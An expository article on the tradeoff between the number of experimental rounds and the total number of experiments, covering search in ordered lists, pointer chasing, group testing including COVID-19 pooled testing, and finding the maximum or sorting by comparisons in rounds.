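# Parallel and sequential experiments: what it costs to have only a few rounds

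## Rounds, batches and the ways to measure what few rounds cost

An experimenter can run experiments one after another, reading each result before choosing the next experiment, or run many at once and read all the results together. Working in sequence usually takes fewer experiments, because early results show which later ones would be a waste, but working in parallel usually takes less time. The number of extra experiments needed to save a given amount of time varies greatly from one problem to another. Researchers have worked it out for many problems, from testing pooled blood samples to finding the lowest point of a function.

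In a *round*, the experimenter chooses a set of experiments, called a *batch*, runs them together and then reads the results. A plan is *adaptive* if earlier results influence the choice of later experiments, and *fully adaptive* if each round contains a single experiment. A *non-adaptive* plan fixes every experiment before any result comes in, so it has only one round. In mathematical models, an experiment is called a *query*, such as one comparison of two numbers or one evaluation of a function. A method's *query complexity* is the total number of queries it needs over all its rounds.

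Huseynzade (2025) formalizes these definitions in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*. A strategy names a batch of memory cells, receives all their contents together, and may choose its next batch by any rule that uses the contents received so far. Reads and rounds are counted, but computation between rounds is not. Huseynzade counts the first batch as a round, while Canonne and Gur, who studied the same tradeoff for randomized algorithms, do not, so the same plan can have three rounds in one paper and two in the other.

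Forecasters of AI progress care about the tradeoff because automated researchers could run many more experiments at once without shortening the chain of experiments that build on one another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that experiments have *serial depth*, a chain of steps that must each wait for the one before, and that more computing power adds parallel streams of experiments but does not shorten any single stream. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts that such chains may set a minimum time for a project like a cancer cure, but thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent of one another and can be pursued in parallel.

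### Searching an ordered list

Suppose a list of a million items in increasing order contains a value whose position is unknown. Probing a position shows whether the value is at or before that position, or after it. A programmer looking for which of a million successive changes to a program introduced a fault has the same problem, and each probe is a test of one old version.

A round of *k* evenly spaced probes cuts the list into *k* + 1 blocks and shows which one holds the value. The next round divides that block the same way. After *r* rounds the plan can distinguish (*k* + 1)^*r* positions, so (*k* + 1)^*r* must be at least a million to cover the list. With two rounds, 999 probes at positions 1,000, 2,000, ..., 999,000 narrow the search to a block of 1,000 items, and 999 more find the position inside it.

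| Rounds | Probes per round | Total probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Almost all the benefit of adapting comes from the second round, which saves 998,001 probes. The third saves another 1,701, and going from six rounds to twenty saves 34.

A single round needs so many probes because the experimenter must prepare for every possible answer. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) gives a short calculation of the chance of success. Suppose that the value is equally likely to be any of *n* items and that *q* probes in one round cut the list into *q* + 1 blocks. The value falls into a given block of *b* items with probability *b*/*n*, and the experimenter, with no probes left, then guesses the right item with probability 1/*b*. The product is 1/*n* whatever the size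 of the block, so the total chance of success is (*q* + 1)/*n*, wherever the probes are placed. With a million items, a thousand probes in one round succeed about once in a thousand tries, while two thousand probes split evenly over two rounds can find the value every time.

By the same cutting, a search that finishes in *r* rounds must shrink the list by a factor of *n*^(1/*r*) in each round, which takes *n*^(1/*r*) − 1 probes. The total is *r* × (*n*^(1/*r*) − 1), or roughly *r* × *n*^(1/*r*). Dropping the −1 matters only when each round cuts the list into few blocks. For twenty rounds, the rough formula gives 40 probes, while the true count is 20.

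Brânzei and colleagues prove that no other plan can do much better. Any deterministic method that always finds a randomly placed value in *r* rounds needs, on average, at least *r* × *n*^(1/*r*)/(2*e*) − *r* probes, where *e* is about 2.718, even if probes also reveal an exact hit. For a million items and two rounds, this bound is about 366 probes, against 1,998 for the even-spacing plan. The gap is a factor of about five, but for a fixed number of rounds that factor does not grow with the list.

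The table also shows that parallel probes speed up a search by much less than their number. Using 999 probes per round instead of one cuts the rounds from 20 to 2 but takes about a hundred times as many probes in total. Getting from two rounds to one takes about a thousand times as many probes per round. Snir (1985) proved in *On Parallel Searching* that a search with *p* probes per round needs at least log(*n* + 1)/log(*p* + 1) rounds in the worst case. So making *p* probes per round speeds up the search by a factor of only log₂(*p* + 1), which is about ten for 999 probes.

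The number of rounds affects other problems quite differently from ordered search. If the million items are in no order, a probe that misses rules out only one item. Brânzei and colleagues show that the best randomized method needs about 1,000,000 probes on average in one round, 750,000 in two, and 500,000 when fully adaptive. Extra rounds help here only because the experimenter can stop once the item is found.

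Pointer chasing, the problem that Huseynzade analyses, is at the other extreme. The input is a row of tables, and each entry on the trail gives the position to read in the next table. With 20 tables of 1,000 entries each, a reader who follows the trail needs 20 rounds and makes one read in each. A reader with fewer rounds must read some tables in full, because the position of the relevant entry depends on a table not yet read. For *L* tables of *m* entries, and *r* rounds with *r* no larger than *L*, the exact minimum is (*L* − *r*) × *m* + *r* reads. In this example, the minimum is 1,019 reads in 19 rounds, 10,010 in ten and 19,001 in one. Every round removed adds 999 reads. Going from one round to two therefore saves only about a twentieth of the reads, whereas it saves nearly all the reads needed to search an ordered list.

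### Total, batch size and elapsed time

Three quantities are easy to confuse in such comparisons. The total number of experiments determines the cost of materials and labour. The number of experiments per round determines how much equipment must be available at once. Elapsed time depends on the number of rounds and how long each lasts.

Fewer rounds save time only if a whole batch can run at once. Suppose that each probe of the million-item list takes a day and costs 10 dollars. Probing one item at a time takes 20 days and costs 200 dollars. The two-round plan takes 2 days and costs 19,980 dollars if the laboratory has 999 test benches. With only 100 benches, each of the two batches takes 10 days, so the plan takes as long as probing one item at a time and costs about 100 times as much. The three-round plan has 99 probes per round, which fit on the 100 benches, so it takes 3 days and costs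 2,970 dollars. The non-adaptive plan has the fewest rounds but would take 10,000 days on 100 benches.

The best plan therefore depends on what the experimenter is trying to save. Earlier researchers on computing with uncertain data, where a query reveals the exact value of an item, mostly tried to keep the total number of queries low. Erlebach (2021), in *Round-Competitive Algorithms for Uncertainty Problems with Parallel Queries*, instead allows *k* parallel queries per round and tries to minimize the number of rounds, which is a sensible target for an experimenter who has already paid for the benches. Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, describe applications where the number of rounds largely determines the elapsed time, because many evaluations can run in parallel but each one is slow. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, where each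 evaluation has to wait for people to respond.

Elapsed time also includes whatever happens between rounds. Snir's processors share one memory, and parallel search reaches its full speedup if they can all read the same cell at once. If only one processor at a time can read a cell, passing on the location of the next block to search takes so long that it cancels the gain from simultaneous look-ups. Computer scientists call the longest chain of dependent steps in a parallel computation its *depth*. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2018) explain in *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* that depth includes operations that are not queries, whereas a count of rounds leaves them out.

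### Three measures of the cost

The most direct measure is how much the total number of experiments grows when the number of rounds is capped and the experimenter must still complete the same task. The *r* × *n*^(1/*r*) rule for ordered lists and the exact formula for pointer chasing are results of this kind.

A second measure is based on the quality of the result, with almost no limit on the number of queries. An algorithm is *r*-adaptive if it works in *r* rounds and no query depends on the answer to another query in the same round. Each round may contain polynomially many queries, meaning at most some fixed power of the problem size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For optimization problems, Balkanski and Singer define the *adaptive complexity* as the smallest number of rounds in which some algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible value, such as a third, for problems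 of any size.

On this measure, searching an ordered list of a million items takes only one round, because the 999,999 probes needed are well within the allowance. Rounds matter here only when the number of possibilities grows faster than any polynomial. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 items out of 100, so an algorithm that looks for the best 50 cannot try every choice at once and has to use the results of one round to decide where to look in the next. A proof that such a problem needs many rounds is strong evidence that running more experiments in parallel cannot replace those rounds, because the proof holds even for an experimenter with a vast supply of equipment.

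The third measure, the *adaptivity gap*, compares the value of two plans that follow the same rules about what the experimenter may probe. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) defines it as the largest ratio, over all instances of a problem, between the value of the best adaptive plan and that of the best non-adaptive one. In an invented lottery, a draw produces a number from one to ten, and a player wins by making the draw and opening the box with that number. Each player has two moves. An adaptive player makes the draw, opens the matching box and always wins. A non-adaptive player must choose both moves in advance, so the best plan is to make the draw and open an arbitrary box, which wins one time in ten. The ratio for this lottery is 10, and with a hundred boxes it would be 100.

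So the gap is unbounded for general value functions, and useful results require some restriction on how the probed items combine. Rubinstein and Singla (2026) study the gap in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* for items with independent random values, with one set of rules limiting which items the player may probe and another limiting which probed items the player may keep.

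### Bounds and notation

An *upper bound* on the number of queries or rounds a problem needs is proved by describing a method that never uses more than that number. A *lower bound* is a proof that no method, including those nobody has thought of yet, can solve the problem with fewer than a certain number.

Huseynzade's proof of the lower bound for pointer chasing uses a common device, an imaginary adversary who fills in the tables as the reads arrive. The adversary gives every entry off the trail its own position number, so even a complete table reveals nothing about the route. Whenever a read hits the current end of the trail, the adversary extends the trail to an unread entry in the next table that still has one. The trail can then stop at only one new table per round, and it passes straight through a table only if the reader has already read all of it. With *r* rounds, at most *r* tables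 can take a single read each, and every other table takes *m* reads. Huseynzade also wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

*Big-O notation* gives bounds without their constant factors. A quantity is O(*f*(*n*)) if, for all large enough *n*, it is at most some constant times *f*(*n*). It is Ω(*f*(*n*)) if it is at least some positive constant times *f*(*n*), and Θ(*f*(*n*)) if both hold. Brânzei and colleagues can therefore give the number of queries for ordered search as Θ(*r* × *n*^(1/*r*)), even though their lower and upper bounds for a million items in two rounds are 366 and 1,998. The base of a logarithm inside the brackets does not matter, since changing it only multiplies the logarithm by a constant.

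A tilde over the letter hides smaller factors as well. Balkanski and Singer proved an upper bound of order log *n* and a lower bound of order log *n*/log log *n* on the adaptive complexity of their problem, which they give as Θ̃(log *n*). For a million items, the two bounds are about 20 and 4.6, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored.

Log log *n* is the logarithm of the logarithm. It typically appears when each round reduces the number of remaining candidates to its square root instead of dividing it by a fixed number. A million candidates become 1,000, then about 32, then 6, then 2.4, and a fifth round finishes the search. The *iterated logarithm*, log\* *n*, grows even more slowly. It is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. Starting from a million, the results are 19.9, 4.3, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, so log\* of a million is 5.

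| *n* | log₂ *n* | log₂ log₂ *n* | log\* *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 10¹² | 39.9 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 265.8 | 8.1 | 5 |

The value of *n* in the last row is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The iterated logarithm does not reach 6 until *n* passes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. So a method that needs log\* *n* rounds needs at most five on any input that could physically exist, up to a constant factor.

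## Group testing: finding a few defective items by testing pools

In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed a way to screen US army recruits for syphilis with fewer tests. A laboratory could mix blood from several men and test the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them, and only after a positive result would the laboratory test each man separately. In the general problem, called *group testing*, *k* of *n* items are defective. A test on a pool of items is positive if at least one of them is defective, and negative otherwise. The experimenter may pool any items together and wants to find all the defective ones with as few tests as possible.

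Dorfman's scheme takes two rounds. The first tests pools that each mix samples from *s* people, and the second individually tests everyone in the positive pools. If a share *p* of people are infected, a pool tests positive with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*, so the scheme uses an average of 1/*s* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s* tests per person. At a prevalence of 1%, the best pool size is 11, which needs an average of 196 tests per 1,000 people, with 91 in the first round and 105 in the second. For rare diseases, Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, give a rule of thumb of about 1/√*p* people per pool, which uses about 2√*p* tests per person.

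This is a fifth as many tests as testing everyone individually, but more than twice the theoretical minimum. That minimum is about 81 tests per 1,000 people, regardless of how many rounds the laboratory uses.

### The counting bound and adaptive splitting

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of tests. *T* tests have 2^*T* possible combinations of results. A method that always finds the defective items must get a different combination for each possible set of them, so 2^*T* must be at least the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. When defective items are rare, this requires about *k* × log₂(*n*/*k*) tests, plus a smaller term proportional to *k*. For 100 defective items in a million, the exact bound is 1,469 tests. If each item is instead defective with probability *p*, independently of the others, the bound is *H*(*p*) tests per item, where *H*(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*)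 + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)). When *p* is 1%, the bound is 0.081 tests per item.

Allowing some chance of error hardly loosens the bound. According to *Group Testing*, the standard survey of the field (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), the chance of success with *T* tests is at most 2^*T* divided by the number of possible defective sets, so each test fewer halves this limit. With 1,450 tests in the example, no method can succeed more than about three times in a million.

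A fully adaptive experimenter can nearly reach the bound by repeated halving. The experimenter divides the million items into 100 groups of 10,000, tests each group, and then tests half of each positive group. If that half is negative, the other half must contain a defective item and needs no separate test. After at most 14 halvings, a single defective item remains. The experimenter sets it aside, tests the rest of the group again, and continues until the rest is negative. Finding each defective item takes at most 15 tests, and each group needs one final negative test, so the total is at most 1,600. The laboratory can search all the groups in parallel, but a group with one defective item may take 16 rounds, and a group with three may take 46.

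### Certainty in a single round

A single round requires far more tests if the experimenter must be certain of the answer. The usual designs ensure that, for any *k* items that might be defective and any other item, some pool contains the other item and none of the *k*. Without such a pool, if those *k* items were all defective, the results would be the same whether or not the other item was defective too. Aldridge and colleagues report that somewhat weaker conditions also suffice, but the number of tests required remains of the same order.

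A short argument shows why the number of pools grows with the square of *k*. Suppose that an item is in only *k* pools and shares each of them with other items. If one companion in each pool is defective, all the item's pools are positive, and the results don't show whether the item itself is defective. So an item without a pool to itself must be in at least *k* + 1 pools. If we set aside one such item and all its pools, the remaining pools must still satisfy the condition for *k* − 1 defective items, so another item must be in at least *k* of them, and so on. The total is at least (*k* + 1) + *k* + ... + 1, or (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2. The only way to avoid this bound is to test every item individually.

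For 100 defective items in a million, this bound is 5,151 tests, and a later refinement raises it to about 8,800, more than five times what adaptive splitting needs. The best lower bounds for large *n* are of order *k*² × log *n*/log *k*. Random pools achieve certainty with on the order of *k*² × log *n* tests, or about 280,000 in this example. De Bonis (2016), in *Constraining the Number of Positive Responses*, calls closing the gap between these bounds a major open problem in combinatorics.

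### Two rounds: a short list, then single tests

The cost falls sharply if the first round may leave a few healthy items under suspicion. In the example of a million items with 100 defective, a two-round plan can work like this:

1. Put each item in 12 random pools of 6,800 items each. This takes 1,765 pools.
2. Test all the pools at once. A pool of this size has an almost even chance of containing a defective item, so about half of them come back positive.
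3. Clear every item that is in a negative pool. A healthy item stays under suspicion only if all 12 of its pools are positive, which happens to about one healthy item in 4,800. The list of suspects then holds about 208 healthy items and all 100 defective ones.
4. In the second round, test the 308 suspects singly.

The average total is 2,073 tests. If the tests are accurate, the answer is always correct, and an unlucky choice of pools only makes the list of suspects longer. A single-round plan needs so many more tests because it must rule out every healthy item, no matter which items are defective.

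This saving depends on overlapping pools. With separate pools, as in Dorfman's scheme, two rounds would take about 2√(*nk*), or 20,000 tests. De Bonis describes Li's extension of that scheme to *f* rounds, in which each round divides the remaining suspects into smaller separate groups. It takes about *f* × *k* × (*n*/*k*)^(1/*f*) tests, the same rule as for searching an ordered list, applied to *k* searches at once. Three rounds take about 6,500 tests and four take 4,000. The formula never gives fewer than about 2,500 tests, however many rounds there are, so two rounds with overlapping pools need fewer tests than any number of rounds with separate ones.

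The 2,073 figure is an average over random defective sets, but two rounds also suffice for a worst-case guarantee of order *k* × log *n*. *Optimal Multistage Group Testing Algorithm for 3 Defectives* (Vorobyev, 2020) reports that the best known guarantee for large *k* is *e* × ln 2, or about 1.88, times the leading term of the counting bound.

### What a third and fourth round add

Mézard and Toninelli proved that, for large *n*, a two-round plan that must identify the defective items with certainty needs on average at least 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as many tests as the counting bound. Damaschke and Muhammad then showed that four rounds are enough to remove this excess.

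Their method divides the items into several times as many cells as there are defective items, so that most cells with any defective item have exactly one. The first round tests each cell once. In the second round, the experimenter applies a single-round design to each positive cell. The design identifies the defective item if there is only one, and otherwise reveals that there are several. One such design puts every item in the same number of pools but gives each item a different combination. A lone defective item then turns exactly that number of pools positive, while several turn more pools positive. The experimenter merges the few cells that contain several defective items and applies the short-list method to them in the third and fourth rounds. The second round uses most of the tests, about log₂(*n*/*k*) per defective item, which is the lowest rate that the counting bound allows.

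Worst-case guarantees are harder to obtain, and researchers have matched the bound only for very small numbers of defective items. *A New Algorithm for Two-Stage Group Testing* (Vorobyev, 2019) gives a two-round method that finds two defective items with about 2 × log₂ *n* tests, as few as a fully adaptive method needs. The 2020 paper gives a five-round method that finds three defective items with about 3 × log₂ *n* tests, which also matches a fully adaptive method.

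Such results describe the limit of very large *n*, and convergence can be slow. In *On a Hypergraph Approach to Multistage Group Testing Problems*, D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016) calculated exactly how many tests a four-round method needs to find up to two defective items. The method is optimal in this limit, but for a million items it takes 48 tests against a counting bound of 39, and for 10¹⁸ items it takes 139 against 119.

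### Accepting a small chance of error

If an experimenter accepts a small chance of a wrong answer, the number of tests needed in one round drops from order *k*² × log *n*/log *k* or more to order *k* × log *n*. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (2025) notes that the number drops to the same order if the experimenter still wants certainty but accepts a list with a few mistakes. The first round of the short-list method is such a plan, since its only mistakes are healthy items listed as possibly defective.

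In *Optimal group testing* (2019), Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues found exactly when a single round is as good as a fully adaptive method. They assumed that the number of defective items, *k*, grows as *n*^θ, where *n* is the total number of items and θ is between 0 and 1. For large *n*, the number of tests needed in one round is the larger of *k* × log₂(*n*/*k*), which is the counting bound, and *k* × log₂(*k*)/ln 2.

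The expression with log₂ *k* reflects the risk that defective items hide one another. In a good design about half the pools are positive, which means putting each item in *L* pools, where *L* is about *T* × ln 2/*k*. A defective item is hidden if each of its *L* pools contains another defective item, which has a chance of about 1 in 2^*L*. Swapping a hidden item for a healthy one whose pools are all positive would leave every test result the same. To avoid this ambiguity with *k* defective items, 2^*L* must exceed *k*, so *L* must be at least log₂ *k* and *T* at least *k* × log₂(*k*)/ln 2.

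The two expressions are equal when θ = ln 2/(1 + ln 2), or about 0.41, which for a million items means about 286 defective ones. Below this exponent, a single round is optimal to leading order. Above it, a single round needs more tests than the optimum, and the difference grows with θ. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved that no single-round design can avoid these extra tests, but that two rounds can.

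| Defective items in a million | θ | Tests in one round | Tests in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 14,400 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2/3 | 192,000 | 66,000 |

These are only the leading terms, and at this size the lower-order terms still matter. For 10,000 defective items, for example, the exact counting bound is about 80,800.

Hahn-Klimroth and Loick (2019), in *Optimal Adaptive Group Testing*, describe the two-round method. The first round uses slightly more tests than the counting bound and estimates who is infected, with few errors compared with *k*. In the second round, the laboratory tests everyone on the presumed-infected list individually, which takes about *k* tests. At the same time, it pools samples from everyone else, among whom at most *k*/ln *n* infected people remain. Both parts take a number of tests proportional to *k*, which becomes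 negligible beside *k* × ln *n* as the population grows. The method needs fewer tests than the short-list method because it uses more information from the first round. Every pool containing a wrongly suspected healthy person also contains someone infected, whereas about half of an infected person's pools contain no other infected person. The algorithm uses this difference to separate the two groups, while the short-list method only clears everyone in a negative pool.

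All these designs require a good estimate of how many items are defective, because a pool is most informative when it is positive about half the time. If the number is unknown, a single round has to include pools of many sizes. Bshouty (2026), in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, showed that finding any ℓ of the defective items in one such round, with a constant chance of success, takes on the order of ℓ × log²(*n*/ℓ) tests. An experimenter who knows the total, *d*, needs only about ℓ × log(*n*/*d*). The proof shows that a fixed pool yields useful information only if its size suits the true number of defective items. An experimenter who doesn't know that number can therefore do little better than run a separate design for each guess of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which for a million items means about 20 designs. A preliminary round would avoid most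 of these extra tests, since Aldridge and colleagues describe ways to estimate the number of defective items with on the order of log *n* tests.

Extra rounds also help when each test reveals more. In *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (2026), a test on an ordered pool identifies the first defective item in it. One round then needs on the order of *k* × log *k* tests, regardless of population size. With *m* rounds, the logarithm is applied *m* times, so two rounds need on the order of *k* × log log *k* tests.

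### When a fixed share of the items is defective

The results on exponents assume that defective items become rarer as the population grows, but the prevalence of a disease does not fall just because the population is larger. When the infected share is fixed, a single round of pooling loses all its advantage over individual testing. Aldridge proved in 2019 that a single-round design with fewer than *n* tests for *n* people has a chance of error that does not shrink to zero as *n* grows. Bay, Price and Scarlett later showed that the chance of error approaches 1 if the number of tests is, for example, 0.9*n*. Errors occur because, in a large population, there will be a person whose every pool contains someone else who is infected, so the tests cannot show whether that person is infected.

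The second round therefore helps more here than anywhere else in group testing. The table gives the average number of tests at 1% prevalence with accurate tests, calculated from formulas in the two surveys.

| Plan | Rounds | Tests per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone singly | 1 | 1,000 |
| Dorfman's scheme, pools of 11 | 2 | 196 |
| 25 × 25 grids, one pool per row and column, then suspects singly | 2 | 135 |
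| Each person in five pools of 63, then suspects singly | 2 | 111 |
| Groups of 64, then repeated halving | fully adaptive | 81 |

The second round can save 889 tests, and all further adaptivity saves another 30. Halving practically meets the counting bound of 80.8.

Aldridge and Ellis also consider a one-round grid that tests nine people with six pools, or 667 tests per 1,000 people. At 1% prevalence, it classifies all nine correctly at least 99% of the time. This does not contradict Aldridge's theorem, because among thousands of such grids some will almost certainly give an ambiguous result.

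Pooling becomes useless at high prevalence, even when each test can depend on earlier results. Fischer, Klasner and Wegener proved that testing everyone individually is optimal once prevalence reaches (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. At this prevalence, a pool of two is negative with probability 0.618² = 0.382, so its result is as uncertain as that of a single test. At higher prevalence, the pool's result is more predictable than a single test's, so it is less informative. If the experimenter knows the exact number of defective items and must be certain of the answer, the proven threshold is 36.9%, and Hu, Hwang and Wang conjecture that the true threshold is one third. Dorfman's scheme stops being worthwhile at a lower prevalence, about 30.7%.

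### Noisy tests

Real tests make mistakes, and in the simplest noisy model each result flips with a fixed probability, so even testing every item once is no longer reliable. When a fixed share of items is defective, the number of tests needed grows as *n* × log *n* under any plan, so the comparison between plans depends on the constant factor. Hintze and colleagues determined that constant for both adaptive and single-round plans in *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (2024). Three rounds are enough to match a fully adaptive plan. With 10% of items defective and a 10% chance of a wrong result, their formulas imply that one round needs about ten times as many tests as three, in the limit of very large *n*. An adaptive plan can identify most of the non-defective items with few tests and repeat tests only on items that still look defective, while a single-round plan has to include enough repeated tests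 for every item.

Less is known about sparser defective items. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) gives exact limits for the two standard random designs in one round, and notes that adaptive plans do much better when θ is large. Scarlett's *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) analysed plans with two and three rounds and found that, for most values of θ, their guarantees were better than the best then known for a single round. It also proves that any plan in this model needs on the order of *k* × log *k* tests. As θ approaches 1, this is far above the noiseless counting bound, so noise increases the number of tests needed no matter how many rounds are allowed. According to Aldridge and colleagues, there is still a gap in this setting between the number of tests the best adaptive methods need and the lower bounds.

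### Pooling during the COVID-19 pandemic

Dorfman's pooling method, the oldest and one of the least efficient, was the most widely used in the pandemic. At the University of Cambridge, for example, about 16,000 students lived in college accommodation, in households of eight on average. From October 2020, students who took part put their swabs into one container per household. If the container tested positive, everyone in the household isolated and took an individual test.

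In the week of 23 November, 9,481 students contributed swabs to 1,927 pools, seven of which tested positive. Follow-up took between 7 and 70 further tests, for a total of between 1,934 and 1,997, about a fifth of what individual testing would have required. Nearly all of these tests were in the first round. With so few infections, larger pools would have saved more tests, but household pools needed no laboratory work to assemble and grouped people who were likely to infect one another. Such clustering reduces the number of tests in Dorfman's scheme, because several infections in one pool trigger only one set of follow-up tests.

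Israel's health ministry approved two single-round methods in August 2020. One of them, P-BEST, tests 384 samples in 48 pools, with each sample in six pools. The counting argument shows that identifying up to five positives among 384 samples takes at least 36 tests, so 48 is not wasteful. In trials with at most five positives, P-BEST usually classified every sample correctly. With many more positives, the results were often not enough to identify who was infected, and there was no second round of tests to find out. Laboratories therefore tried to predict which batches would have high prevalence and tested those samples individually.

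The main reason to stop at one or two rounds was time. A PCR test took four to six hours, and Aldridge and Ellis judged that many laboratories could fit two rounds into a day, but that more might delay results too much. An estimated 70% of transmission happened before symptoms or in the 48 hours after they began, so the delay from extra rounds could easily cause infections that outweighed the saving in tests. In Cambridge, students usually learned their pool's result about eight hours after sending off their swabs, but with the follow-up the whole process took about 48 hours.

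Laboratories under pressure also struggled to keep track of samples through several rounds, and regulators found simple schemes easier to approve. Very large pools also reduced the test's sensitivity. In one set of positive samples, it fell by 9% on average when they were diluted tenfold and by 19% when they were diluted fiftyfold. Rwanda did pilot a method with more than two stages, when infections were rare and tests scarce. Elsewhere, cheap home tests that gave a result in about half an hour eventually removed much of the need for pooling, although they missed more infections than PCR.

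## Finding the largest item and sorting, by comparisons made in rounds

Unlike a pooled test, which covers many items at once, a comparison involves only two items and shows which is larger. In 1975 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model for algorithms that compare many pairs in each round. The model counts comparisons and rounds but not inferences, so an algorithm that finds A larger than B and B larger than C can conclude that A is larger than C without another comparison. Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019), in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, apply the model to crowdsourcing, where many workers can judge pairs at the same time.

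Finding the largest of *n* items and sorting all *n* use the same kind of experiment, and in a single round they require exactly the same number of comparisons. With two or more rounds, finding the largest item takes far fewer comparisons than sorting.

### The largest of a million items

An experimenter with one round must compare every pair to be sure of finding the largest item. Any pair could be the two largest, and if those two are not compared, swapping them would leave every result the same, so the results cannot show which is larger. A million items form 499,999,500,000 pairs. With no limit on rounds, 999,999 comparisons are enough, and a knockout tournament makes exactly that many in 20 rounds. No method can always use fewer, because every item except the largest must lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser.

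With two rounds, the experimenter can divide the items into groups of *g*, compare all pairs within each group, and then compare all pairs of group winners. The first round takes about *ng*/2 comparisons and leaves *n*/*g* winners, so the second takes about (*n*/*g*)²/2. Larger groups mean more comparisons in the first round and fewer in the second. The two rounds take about the same number when *g* is *n*^(1/3), which gives a total of about *n*^(4/3). A million items would form 10,000 groups of 100. The groups need 49,500,000 comparisons and the winners 49,995,000. The total is about 10⁸, one five-thousandth of the number needed in a single round.

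The same method extends to more rounds. If *s* candidates remain and the next round allows *p* comparisons, splitting the candidates into groups of 2*p*/*s* + 1 uses all *p* comparisons and leaves *s*²/(2*p* + *s*) winners. When *p* is much larger than *s*, this is about *s*²/(2*p*), so each round squares the ratio *s*/(2*p*). The ratio starts at *n*/(2*p*), and a single candidate remains when it reaches 1/(2*p*). This takes *r* rounds when 2*p* is about *n*^(1 + 1/(2^*r* − 1)). The exponent is 2 for one round, 4/3 for two, 8/7 for three and 16/15 for four.

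Because the exponent approaches 1 quickly, an experimenter who can make only *n* comparisons per round needs about log log *n* rounds. With a million items and a million comparisons per round, groups of 3 in the first round leave 333,334 candidates, groups of 7 in the second leave 47,620, and groups of 43 in the third leave 1,108. A fourth round can compare all the remaining pairs. For a trillion items and a trillion comparisons per round, five rounds are enough.

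### Why three rounds are not enough

Valiant's proof that no method does better uses an adversary, as the lower bound for pointer chasing does. The adversary settles the order of the items only after seeing which pairs the algorithm compares. By Turán's theorem, a standard result about graphs, any *p* comparisons among *s* candidates leave a set of at least *s*²/(2*p* + *s*) candidates, no two of which have been compared. The adversary declares the items in this set larger than all the others. Each of them has then won all its comparisons, so any of them could still be the largest, and the comparisons give no information about their order. *CIS 786 Homework 3 Solution Outline* (Gerbessiotis, 2004) uses Turán's theorem to bound the number of comparisons needed in two rounds.

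Räcke's *Lower Bounds* shows that the adversary can repeat this step in every round. The adversary is guaranteed to keep as many candidates as equal groups would leave winners, so no method can do better than grouping. With a million items and a million comparisons per round, the adversary can keep at least 1,108 candidates after three rounds, the same number that groups of 3, 7 and 43 leave. Four rounds are therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

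### Sorting

In a search for the largest item, every item that loses a comparison drops out, so a fixed number of comparisons per round allows more comparisons for each remaining item as the rounds go on. This doesn't happen in sorting, because every item needs a place in the final order and must stay in until the end.

A two-round sorting method picks 1,000 of the million items at random as *pivots* and compares each pivot with every other item, which takes about a billion comparisons. The pivots divide the other items into about 1,000 chunks by rank, and the second round compares all pairs within each chunk. This would take half a billion comparisons if the chunks were equal, but random pivots make them uneven, which raises the average to about a billion. The total grows as *n*^(3/2), whereas finding the largest item in two rounds takes *n*^(4/3).

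With *r* rounds, the experimenter can use about *n*^(1/*r*) pivots in every chunk in each round but the last, then compare all pairs within the remaining small chunks in the last round. This takes about *r* × *n*^(1 + 1/*r*) comparisons in total. In effect, the experimenter finds each item's place in the order separately, using the *r* × *n*^(1/*r*) comparisons it takes to search an ordered list. It takes about log *n* rounds to bring *n*^(1/*r*) down to a constant.

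The table gives approximate totals for a million items. The sorting figures for two to four rounds are averages with random pivots.

| Rounds | Comparisons to find the largest | Comparisons to sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 2 | 99 million | 2 billion |
| 3 | 9 million | 370 million |
| 4 | 3.3 million | 170 million |
| Fully adaptive | 999,999 | 19 million |

The contrast is just as large when the number of comparisons per round is fixed. A million items have 1,000,000! possible orders, and telling these orders apart takes at least 18.5 million comparisons. An experimenter with a million comparisons per round therefore needs at least 19 rounds to sort the items, but only four to find the largest.

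Alon, Azar and Vishkin proved in *Tight Complexity Bounds for Parallel Comparison Sorting* that sorting *n* items in a fixed number of rounds *r* takes on the order of *n*^(1 + 1/*r*) comparisons, and that a randomized method achieves this. With *p* comparisons per round, where *p* is at least *n*, sorting takes on the order of log *n*/log(1 + *p*/*n*) rounds.

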